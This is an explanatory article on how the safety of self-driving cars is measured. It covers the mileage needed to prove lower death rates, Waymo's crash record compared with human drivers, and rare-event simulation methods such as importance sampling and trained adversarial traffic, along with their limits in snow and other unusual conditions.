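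Self-driving cars could also shift risk from one group to another. In an invented example, human drivers kill 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians over a certain distance, while self-driving cars kill 30 of each over the same distance. Total deaths fall by 40%, but pedestrian deaths rise by half. Whether that is acceptable is partly a moral question, because pedestrians would face more danger, without being asked, so that people in cars could be safer. A regulator could avoid the problem by requiring self-driving cars to be at least as safe as human drivers for each group separately. Deaths in the smaller groups would be rarer, however, so this would take longer to establish.

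Companies can also start by releasing cars only where they are clearly safer than human drivers, and exclude conditions such as heavy snow. Delaying their use in snow would lead to few extra deaths, because only 365 of the country's fatal crashes in 2024 happened in snow or sleet. If cars that were 10% safer than human drivers did a tenth of the driving in those conditions, they would prevent about four fatal crashes a year.

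## What miles on the road can prove: from RAND's estimate to Waymo's record

To release cars only where they are safer than human drivers, a company first has to find out how safe they are. The obvious method is to drive them a long way and count the crashes. In 2016, two researchers at RAND calculated that judging safety by deaths would take from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. Waymo's cars have now driven about as far as the lowest estimate, and they crash much less often than people do in the same cities, none of which gets much snow.

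### Where the 275 million miles come from

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* begins with the simplest case, a car that kills nobody during the test. If the car's true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − r, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is tiny.

To be 95% confident that the rate is below r, the car has to drive so far that a car with rate r would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a death:

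e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, the year that Kalra and Paddock used. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which would take a test fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. The required distance grows as human driving gets safer. It was 173 million miles at the 1994 rate of 1.73 deaths, and it is 294 million at the rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026.

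The proof is still possible after a death during the test, but it takes more miles. At the 2013 fatality rate, a car with one death needs about 435 million miles to reach the same confidence, and a car with two needs about 580 million.

### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

A car only slightly safer than human drivers will probably fail this test. If its death rate is 20% lower than theirs, it should have about 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles, so it has only a 9% chance of driving that far without one.

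To detect an improvement that small, researchers have to let deaths happen and compare the totals. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would have about 124 deaths and the better car about 99, a difference of 25. Chance alone typically moves a count of 99 up or down by about 10, the square root of 99. The difference is then about 2.5 times the noise, which is the margin in Kalra and Paddock's formula:

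n = car's rate × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (human rate − car's rate))²

The 1.645 limits the risk of passing a car that is no better than a human driver to 5%. The 0.842 gives a car that is better an 80% chance of passing. Because the formula squares the difference between the two rates, small improvements take far more miles to prove than large ones. A car that is 5% better would have to drive 215 billion miles.

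| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than this, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A car that is 20% better than human drivers is in fact better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

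Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so proving a car's injury rate takes about a seventieth of the distance. Large improvements are also much easier to prove than small ones. A car that cut deaths by 80% would probably have two or fewer in 580 million miles, which is enough to show that it is safer than human drivers.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. At four million miles a week, Waymo's fleet now covers 275 million miles in about 16 months, but with passengers on board and the public around it. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had warned that it might be impossible to measure safety accurately until a great many self-driving cars were on the road. Waymo's miles can show whether releasing the cars was a good decision, but the company had to make that decision before it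 had them.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to the company's regularly updated web page, *Safety Impact*. About 92 million of those miles were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

The table compares the number of Waymo cars in crashes with the number expected if human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The ranges allow for chance variation in Waymo's counts but treat the human rate as exact.

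| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

These figures include every crash in which a Waymo car was hit or hit something, whoever was at fault. An injury counts even if the injured person was outside the Waymo.

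The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the 169 human drivers would have had, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A careful driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind at a red light. Waymo's cars had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists, so the record gives no sign that they shift risk onto pedestrians.

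Results for single cities can look more certain than they are. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta. At the human rate, its cars would have had about 1.9 such crashes, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having none.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The expected figures come from police crash records and official estimates of how far people drive in the counties where Waymo operates. Researchers include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to compare. They count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves, to match how Waymo's cars are counted. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles but two vehicles in a crash, or one per 100 miles.

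Waymo then raises the human injury rate to account for crashes that don't reach the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and the true share may differ from city to city. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so it may understate the human rates for those.

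Finally, Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive within each city. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does three-fifths of its driving downtown, human drivers following the same pattern would average 4.4. Comparing the fleet with 2.8 would understate its safety relative to human drivers, because it does more of its driving where crashes are more common.

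The same adjustment isn't possible for time of day or weather, because the official figures for human mileage are annual averages. Human crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison with human drivers is biased against a fleet that drives more at night than people do and in favor of one that drives less.

### The insurance institute's count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a research body funded by American car insurers. To account for unreported crashes, its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) removed minor crashes from the self-driving total instead of adding estimated crashes to the human total.

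The researchers began with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. After removing duplicates and cases that didn't qualify, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway, they were left with 736 crashes. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. Only 159 crashes met that standard, including the doubtful ones. The companies' reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes they judged clearly reportable and 16% of those they ruled out, so the researchers' judgements seem sensible.

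Of the 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. These cars had covered about 50 million miles, so their crash rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

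Both methods show fewer crashes for Waymo's cars, but the size of the reduction sometimes differs. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer crashes of all severities and 76% fewer injury crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's human benchmark there is 6.71 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, and the institute's is 1.27. Waymo's benchmark includes unreported crashes, which explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, since the institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive.

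Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is 47% below the institute's lower benchmark, even though it includes minor injuries that the institute would have left out. A reader who distrusts Waymo's adjustments therefore has much less reason to doubt that there is a benefit than to doubt its size.

The institute's sample is too small to answer many narrower questions. Three of the 64 crashes involved cyclists, a rate 19% higher than for human drivers, but the 95% range runs from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo's later record is much better evidence about cyclists, with nine injury crashes involving them where 65 would be expected.

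### Deaths

Waymo says its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it publishes no separate figure for them. By RAND's estimate this is right, since even 271 million miles without a death would fall just short of the 275 million needed.

RAND's rate counts people killed. Counting vehicles in fatal crashes, as Waymo does for injuries, gives a higher human rate, because many fatal crashes involve two or more vehicles. In the institute's data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 2.2 times per 100 million miles away from freeways. At that rate, they would have been involved in about 1.1 over the 50 million miles in that study. Waymo had none, which is unsurprising because a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a one in three chance of the same result.

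At that rate, 271 million miles would bring about six fatal crashes. Any fatal crashes Waymo has had since 2024 should be among its three serious ones, unless it is still waiting for a police report. If all three were fatal, the result would be inconclusive, since a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time. If only one was fatal, the evidence would be stronger, since such a fleet would have one or fewer less than 2% of the time. Waymo could therefore already learn something from its number of fatal crashes, and could publish it with a range.

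### What critics doubt

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) argues that the evidence doesn't settle the question, and that there are better ways to prevent road deaths even if the cars prove to be safer. The institute's later study has weakened the first claim for the kind of driving Waymo does. The second claim is about priorities, which crash rates can't settle.

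Others say the average human driver is a poor standard, which Streetsblog USA (2026) calls "way too low". Teoh and colleagues accept that beating it doesn't make a car safe. A crash rate for sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re have compared Waymo's cars with recent human-driven models, which have better safety equipment than older ones. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those newer cars and 92% fewer than the whole driving population, so the age of human-driven cars explains little of the gap.

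Empty cars explain more, because a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure. Of the 64 crashes in the institute's data, 31 involved empty Waymos. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used reports from several companies to measure how empty cars affect crash severity. Someone was injured in 66% of comparable human crashes but 28% of driverless ones. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in severity.

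This affects how often a crash injures someone, but not how often the cars crash. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. That is a good answer, although it doesn't show how much injuries would fall if every Waymo carried a passenger.

Quartz (2026) reports another concern, that Waymo's cars have driven only on city roads the company had already mapped. This concern applies more strongly to weather.

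### What the total hides

Waymo says the cities in its figures get no appreciable snow, so neither its data nor the human benchmark includes driving in snow. Even if it had snowed there, the total would be a poor measure of safety in snow.

Suppose that one in every 1,000 of the 271 million miles, or about 271,000 miles, had been in heavy snow. Under RAND's formula, the fleet would need 275 million miles in snow alone, about 1,000 times as many. At four million miles a week, with the same share in snow, that would take more than 1,300 years. If human drivers were ten times as likely to die per mile in heavy snow as they are overall, the fleet would need only a tenth as many snowy miles, but driving them would still take about 130 years.

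The total would also barely change if the cars drove terribly in snow. If their injury crash rate there were 100 times their normal rate, 271,000 miles in snow would add about 18 injury crashes to the 183. The published reduction would fall from 82% to 80%, which is still within the range that chance alone could explain.

The record also leaves out cases where a car drives into a flood or blocks an ambulance, unless this causes a crash that injures someone or sets off an airbag. It leaves out every case where a car enters a closed freeway lane, because the comparison doesn't cover freeways.

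When Waymo pauses its service in a storm, its record leaves out the most dangerous miles, while the human benchmark still includes people who drove through the storm. As a hypothetical example, if people did 5% of their driving in storms and crashed three times as often there, an equally skilled robotaxi that stayed parked in storms would have a crash rate 9% lower than theirs. This difference is far too small to explain an 82% reduction. But the more consistently a company avoids a condition, the less its record can show about how its cars would handle it.

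In the institute's study, only 2 of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on wet roads. That might mean the cars are good in rain or that they rarely drove in it. Teoh and colleagues did not know how many miles the cars had driven on wet roads, so they could not tell which.

### Old miles and new software

RAND's formula assumes that the car stays the same throughout the test. Waymo keeps changing its software and has added new vehicles, yet its total includes all miles since it began driving without human drivers.

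Waymo's fleet had covered 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to company figures in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring the cars. More than a third of the 271 million miles therefore date from the first half of 2026. This makes the total more relevant to the current cars, but a bad update could still go unnoticed in it. If an update had made the cars as dangerous as human drivers for 10 million miles, or about two and a half weeks, the overall reduction would have been 79% instead of 82%.

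Judging each version separately would solve that problem but leave too little data on deaths. If Waymo made a major change every three months, each version would drive about 52 million miles. That is plenty to detect a large change in injury crashes, but less than a fifth of what RAND's formula requires for deaths. Vehicle safety researchers often pool data for this reason. Pooling is more reasonable when updates make small improvements than when an update changes how a car behaves in a rare situation, such as at a dark traffic signal. Waymo says that before putting each release on the road, it evaluates it by other methods, including simulation, which can produce rare events much faster than driving.

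### Crashes at dawn and dusk

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) tried to separate conditions in an earlier study, *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*. They matched each of 548 California crashes involving self-driving cars with five human crashes at similar places and times. They reported that self-driving cars were 5.25 times as likely as human-driven cars to crash at dawn or dusk, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 10.8, and about twice as likely to crash while turning. They suggested that rapidly changing light and shadows might confuse the cars' sensors.

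The study compared crashes with other crashes, without knowing how far the cars had driven in each kind of light, so its figure of 5.25 doesn't measure the risk of crashing at dusk. Suppose a self-driving car has 90% fewer crashes than human drivers in daylight and 50% fewer at dusk. It is safer in both, but dusk crashes make up a larger share of its total than of theirs, and this method would give a ratio of 5. The result could mean that the cars are dangerous at dusk or only that their advantage is smaller then.

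The result also depends heavily on the matching. Before matching, dawn and dusk accounted for 3.5% of crashes involving automated cars and 4.9% of those involving human-driven cars, the opposite of the matched result. Rain also showed a reversal, with a larger share of the automated crashes before matching but a ratio of only 0.34 afterwards. The unmatched data included cars with driver assistance, which may explain part of both reversals. Some of the self-driving cars also had a person driving when they crashed.

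The California crashes were also early, taken from reports up to June 2023. Waymo had driven about 10 million driverless miles by the end of that year, less than 4% of its current total.

Later evidence on turning is more favourable. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. However, an AI model sorted the crashes using the companies' written descriptions, and a check that didn't rely on the model did not confirm the result under every weighting of the data. Waymo's 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections is stronger evidence because it is based on crashes per mile.

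None of the later studies tested dawn and dusk again. Jang didn't examine them, and Teoh and colleagues counted them as daylight. Waymo's cars record when and where they drive, so the company could calculate its own crash rate at dusk. To compare that rate with human drivers', researchers would also need to know how far people drive at each hour, which the annual averages don't show.

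## Simulating rare crashes: from reweighted traffic to generated blizzards

Waymo's fleet might need more than a thousand years to drive the snowy miles RAND's formula requires. A computer can simulate those miles without endangering anyone, and it can repeat the same storm after every software update. But simulating ordinary driving until crashes occur takes too long, even on a computer. Researchers therefore make dangerous moments more common in the simulation, then correct the results to account for this.

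### Why plain simulation is slow

If a crash has probability p in each simulated run, N runs produce about N × p crashes. Chance typically moves that count up or down by its square root, so the relative error is about 1 ÷ √(N × p). To bring the relative error down to ε, a researcher needs about this many runs:

N ≈ 1 ÷ (p × ε²)

Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million crash with an error of 10% takes 100 million simulation runs. About 100 of them end in a crash, and the rest provide almost no information. Testing a car that is ten times as safe takes ten times as many runs.

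### Making crashes common and weighting them

Importance sampling simulates dangerous events more often than they occur, then weights the results to recover their true frequency. Let P(x) be the probability of a traffic situation x on real roads and q(x) its probability in the simulation. The true crash rate is the sum of P(x) over every situation that ends in a crash. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

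crash rate = sum of P(x) = sum of q(x) × [P(x) ÷ q(x)]

The expression on the right is what a researcher gets, on average, by weighting each simulated crash by P(x) ÷ q(x), counting every other run as zero, and averaging over all the runs. This works for any q that doesn't rule out a situation in which the car could crash.

As a toy case, suppose a car crashes only when another car cuts in suddenly, which happens in 1 run in 10,000, and then brakes hard, which happens in 1 in 100. If the two events are independent, the crash rate is one in a million. Now simulate each event half the time. Both happen in a quarter of the runs, and each crash gets this weight:

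(0.0001 ÷ 0.5) × (0.01 ÷ 0.5) = 0.000004

About 75 of 300 runs end in a crash. The weights of those crashes add up to 0.0003, and dividing by 300 gives the correct crash rate of one in a million. The number of crashes varies by chance by about 7.5, or 10%, so 300 of these runs estimate the crash rate as precisely as 100 million plain ones.

The toy case is easy because the car can crash in only one way. Suppose its software also has a fault that causes a crash in one in a million ordinary runs, with no cut-in and no hard braking. The true crash rate is now two in a million. But only a quarter of the simulated runs are ordinary, so 300 runs have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing the fault, and the estimate almost always stays at one in a million, half the true rate. If the fault did appear, that one crash would have a weight of nearly 4, and the estimate would jump to more than 1%.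 Statisticians still call the method unbiased because its estimates would average out to the true rate over endless repetitions.

Weights also vary widely when the simulation changes many probabilities at once. For example, the other drivers might make 100 choices between two actions that have real probabilities of 25% and 75% but are equally likely in the simulation. Each choice then multiplies the run's weight by 0.5 or 1.5. The average weight is still 1, but a typical run has a weight below one millionth, and a few runs with enormous weights determine the result. Liu and Feng warn that this kind of variation can make importance sampling very inefficient in complex traffic.

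### An adaptive search for dangerous traffic

In realistic traffic, nobody knows beforehand which situations to make more common. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, used a program to search for them. They simulated six cars on about 2 km of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. They tested one car, while neural networks drove the other five by imitating people in recorded highway traffic. They described each situation with roughly 500 numbers, including the cars' starting positions and speeds and 404 weights in the network that imitated human drivers.

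The researchers measured danger by the shortest time to collision during a run. Their search, called the cross-entropy method, repeats three steps:

- Run up to 5,000 simulations with the current version of the traffic.
- Pick out the most dangerous runs, for example the worst 1%.
- Shift the traffic towards what those runs have in common, giving more influence to situations that are likelier on real roads.

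After many rounds, the other cars tended to box in the car under test, and the cars behind drove 20% faster. The search produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation, and the gains were largest for the rarest events.

For a test car that steered by camera images, 50,000 reweighted runs estimated the probability of the rarest event about as precisely as 320,000 plain runs. Including the 20,000 runs used for the search, this took between a fifth and a quarter as many runs as plain simulation. For a test car that used lidar, the search took 500,000 runs, and the 100,000 reweighted runs that followed were only about as precise as 250,000 plain ones for the rarest event. A search that long reduces the total number of runs only if the company can use the same traffic again to test later software.

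The reweighted estimates were lower than the plain ones in seven of eight comparisons. The comparisons overlap, so chance may explain some of this, but a search that missed some ways to crash would also produce low estimates, as in the toy case. O'Kelly and colleagues measured danger by the time to collision, calculated from the centre of the car. This made sideswipes look more dangerous than rear-end crashes, so the search produced a lot of sideswipes.

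### Background cars trained on critical moments

Feng, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan achieved much larger savings by training the surrounding traffic (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Nature, 2023). They used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher reward. The network decided when a background car should make an aggressive move, such as cutting in.

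Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to teach a network to cause crashes because of the curse of rarity, so the researchers kept only the moments when a crash was possible within about a second and joined them together. In a first exercise, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while a network trained on all the data made no progress.

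In the main test, the reward depended on how precise the crash estimate was, so causing as many crashes as possible was not the best strategy. Background cars drove normally nearly all the time, and only selected cars behaved aggressively at selected moments. This also made the weights less erratic than they would have been if everything had changed at once.

On a simulated two-lane highway, plain simulation needed 190 million runs of 400 metres each to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. With the trained traffic, 91,000 runs were enough, about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were 20,000 times as common in the trained traffic as in normal traffic, but the crashes had unequal weights, so the number of runs fell by only about a tenth of that factor. On 25-km trips, the length of a typical American commute, the number of runs fell from 1.7 million to 1,800.

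The group then tested a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, on a highway track and in Mcity, the university's mock town. The tracks had no other traffic. A computer followed the car's position and surrounded it with virtual cars, which Autoware treated as real, so the car could "crash" without touching anything. Reaching the same 30% precision took 156 runs on the highway track and 117 in Mcity. Feng and colleagues estimated that tests with ordinary virtual traffic would have taken 25 million and 21 million runs, more than 100,000 times as many.

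Plain simulation wastes more runs when the event is rarer, which partly explains why the savings are much larger than those of O'Kelly and colleagues. On the two-lane highway, a crash happened about once in 6 million ordinary runs, compared with about once in 100,000 for the rarest event in the lidar experiment.

### A crash rate for a simulated town

In October 2026, the Michigan group published a more complete test in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Recorded traffic contains too few crashes to show how people cause them, so the group gave each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest road users for a while. They then adjusted how often each kind of human error occurred until the mix of crashes matched real statistics.

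*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The researchers then ran a recent version of Autoware for about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity. Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. Autoware is research software, so this result doesn't measure the safety of Waymo's cars.

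Testing a car that crashes this often hardly requires importance sampling, since plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. For a car as safe as a human driver, 100 crashes would take 33 million miles. Detailed simulation is also slow. The 3,500 laps took 936 hours, and at that pace 100 million laps would take about 3,000 years.

The simulation chooses which aggressive moves to try by estimating which ones would make a human-like driver crash. This works well if the car under test has trouble with the same things as people, but a fault peculiar to its software might get no extra testing.

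### Finding a failure or estimating how often it happens

The Autoware tests uncovered some peculiar faults. In one small roundabout, the car replanned its path around a vehicle that edged in, then got stuck, but only when the two were in a particular position relative to each other. The group reported this fault to Autoware's developers, who fixed it. At a junction, the car stopped during a left turn on a green light because its software didn't take traffic lights into account and predicted that a crossing car would continue through a red light.

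Engineers can find and repair faults like these without knowing how often they occur. Searching for any run that ends in a crash is called falsification, and it needs no weights. But the number of failures it finds is a poor measure of how safe the car is. If a search finds 50 ways to crash, each occurring once in 10 billion miles, together they cause one crash every 200 million miles. A single fault that causes a crash every million miles causes 200 times as many crashes as all 50 combined. A regulator deciding whether to allow a car needs to know how often it will crash, and a company choosing which fault to repair first needs at least a rough estimate of how often each one causes a crash.

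An unrestricted search also produces crashes that no driver could avoid, such as a truck swerving into the car at the last moment. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) describes a newer method that searches for dangerous movements of all the surrounding vehicles but penalises those that stray too far from normal traffic. The Michigan researchers also tested Autoware on 14 basic skills separately, leaving out cases that would have required harder braking than human drivers had managed. It passed six of the 14 tests. It hit pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of cases, even though the researchers had given it the pedestrians' exact positions.

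On the real track, a Tesla using an older version of Full Self-Driving passed all ten cases, which involved a dummy car and a dummy child on moving platforms. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a car that fails 10% of such cases would still pass all ten about 35% of the time.

### Generated snow, floods and elephants

These simulations rearrange ordinary traffic in fair weather. Companies are now generating entire scenes, including simulated sensor data. In February, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model. It is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a very large collection of videos and generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce matching camera images and lidar readings.

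Engineers can control a scene by changing the simulated car's path, moving other road users or describing what they want in words, such as snow or dusk. Waymo's examples include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and an elephant in the road. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a scene with lidar readings. Mobileye uses generated scenes for training. A company can also use them in testing to see how its software responds to events its cars have never encountered.

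Waymo's announcement gave no measurements of how realistic the scenes are. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* also notes the lack of benchmark results or independent evaluations. The lidar readings need particular scrutiny because Genie 3 learned from video, which contains no lidar data. If a generated blizzard had convincing snow in the camera image but none in the lidar scan, it would be much easier to drive through than a real one. Starting from a real dashcam video makes the image more faithful, but the model still has to generate the lidar readings without a real recording of them.

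Liu and colleagues suggest using similar tools, NVIDIA's Omniverse and Cosmos, to extend their tests to cameras and lidar. But simulating sensors slows each run. In the Interstate 80 experiment, runs with rendered camera images took about 15 times as long as runs without them.

*Fail2Drive* (2026) offers a way to learn from an imperfect simulator by pairing each unusual route with an ordinary one at the same place and in the same traffic. Any drop in performance must then come from the unusual feature. The paper does not claim that the results carry over to real roads.

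When an engineer generates a blizzard by typing "heavy snow," the scene also comes without a real-world frequency, the numerator of the weight. Unless the company can get that frequency from other records, it can use generated scenes to find failures but not to estimate a crash rate.

### When the simulator and the real car disagree

To check whether a simulator is realistic, researchers can run the same test in the simulator and on a real vehicle. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with a toy-sized indoor car on tracks a few metres across. They compared four set-ups: full simulation, a real car receiving simulated sensor data, a real car with virtual obstacles blended into its real sensor data (mixed reality), and an entirely real test.

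They also compared two driving systems, a modular one that used lidar and an end-to-end network that used a camera. The table shows how many runs ended with the car crashing or leaving its lane.

| Test | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Real test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar system, difficult layout | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, difficult layout | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
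| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator missed the lidar system's failures, which would give a company false confidence, and reported failures of the camera network that didn't happen in reality. Mixed reality matched the real number of failures every time. The samples are small, but a difference of five failures in five runs against none is unlikely to be due to chance.

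When the researchers gave the lidar system the obstacles' exact positions, the real car completed all eight runs, so poor detection had caused its failures. The simulated car's movement was also inaccurate. Its left turns were about 45% too tight and its braking distance was 12% too short, though the braking difference was smaller than the variation between runs. For a slow car on an indoor floor, these movement errors mattered less than the sensor errors, but on ice they could easily matter more.

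Research on this gap has focused more on what the sensors record than on how the vehicle moves. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) classified 235 studies by the part of the problem they addressed. Of these, 84 focused on perception and 21 on how the vehicle steers, brakes and moves, while none dealt with how a car works out its location. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, yet a study that measures only how realistic an image looks can't show whether the car would drive the same way in reality.

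Professional testers have similar worries. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), about 30% of participants emphasised the lack of dynamic simulation, in which the car's actions change what happens next.

An inaccurate simulator can still rank two versions of the software correctly, which is often all that engineers need, but it can also rank them in the wrong order. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) recommends checking for this, because racing cars drive so close to the limit of stability that small errors in grip, sensing or timing have large effects. A taxi descending an icy road is just as close to that limit at a much lower speed.

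### Hazards with a probability of zero

The main objection to importance sampling is that the weights are only as accurate as the assumed frequencies. In the toy case, if sudden cut-ins happen in 1 run in 2,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the true crash rate is five in a million, but the estimate is still one in a million. More runs would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

Assuming that events are independent can distort the estimate even more. If a driver who cuts in suddenly then brakes hard one time in five, instead of one in 100, the true rate of both happening is 20 in a million rather than one. Such links are common on the road, because congestion or a storm can cause several dangerous events at once.

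Leaving a hazard out of the traffic model is worse still, because P(x) = 0 gives it a weight of zero even if an engineer adds it to the simulation by hand and the car crashes every time. The 2023 Michigan experiment modelled road shapes and moving vehicles but not weather, and the 2026 tests covered only dry daytime driving. Blizzards therefore contribute nothing to either crash-rate estimate. That is reasonable for a car that never drives in snow, but neither result can support a decision to allow driving in snow.

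### Snow needs the right grip and the right sensor noise

A useful simulation of the mountain road has to model at least the tyres' grip and the snow's effect on the sensors accurately. If only one of them is accurate, the simulation can still fail to show a crash that could happen on the real road.

Suppose a car is descending the 8% slope at 25 km/h with a reaction time of half a second, and a stopped truck blocks the road. The car needs 24 metres to stop if the friction coefficient is 0.20, and 39 metres if it is 0.15. If the real coefficient is 0.15 and snow in the lidar readings delays detection until the truck is 30 metres away, the real car hits the truck at about 12 km/h.

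The car would pass the test in a simulator that models only the friction or only the lidar noise correctly. With the correct friction but clean lidar, the car might detect the truck at 40 metres and stop with a metre to spare. With realistic lidar noise but a friction coefficient of 0.20, it would stop with 6 metres to spare.

The simulator also has to combine low grip and late detection correctly. If each occurs in 10% of the minutes in a storm and the simulator treats them as independent, they will coincide in 1% of minutes. But if the heaviest snowfall causes both, they might coincide in nearly 10%, and the simulator would underestimate how often the car faces both at once by a factor of nearly ten.

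These frequencies are hard to estimate accurately because cars seldom measure tire grip, and companies that keep their cars out of snow have few recordings of snowy conditions.

### Checking a simulator on a track

O'Kelly and colleagues reply that an adaptive search can still find dangerous situations efficiently when the assumed frequencies are wrong. That makes it useful to engineers looking for faults, but the estimated crash rate is still unreliable.

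Researchers can correct a wrong frequency without rerunning the simulations, because only the weights change. If new data showed that sudden cut-ins happen in 1 run in 2,000, a researcher could multiply the weights in the toy case by five to get the new estimate immediately. A company could publish its crash rate under several plausible frequencies of ice, which would be more informative than one figure with a narrow error range. Changing the weights doesn't help with a hazard the simulator can't produce.

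Researchers can also calibrate the simulated traffic against real crashes, as Liu and colleagues did. Their close match of 2.93 to 3.00 crashes per million miles is reassuring, but some agreement was inevitable because they had adjusted the human errors to fit crash statistics. Correctly predicting figures they had not used, such as the crash rate in another city or in rain, would be stronger evidence. A correct rate for human drivers also doesn't prove that the simulator is right about an automated car, which has different sensors and makes different mistakes.

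Track tests can supply some of the missing evidence. Confirming a crash rate of one in a million directly would take millions of runs, but the rate is the frequency of a dangerous situation multiplied by the chance that the car crashes in it, and that chance may be large enough to measure. If the simulator predicts that a car will fail to stop for a hidden truck on packed snow in 20% of cases, 100 track runs should produce about 20 failures, give or take 4. If there are 40, something in the simulator is wrong. Separate braking and sensor tests could then show whether the error is in how it models grip or detection. The frequency of the situation still has to come from weather records and real driving, including winter test drives.

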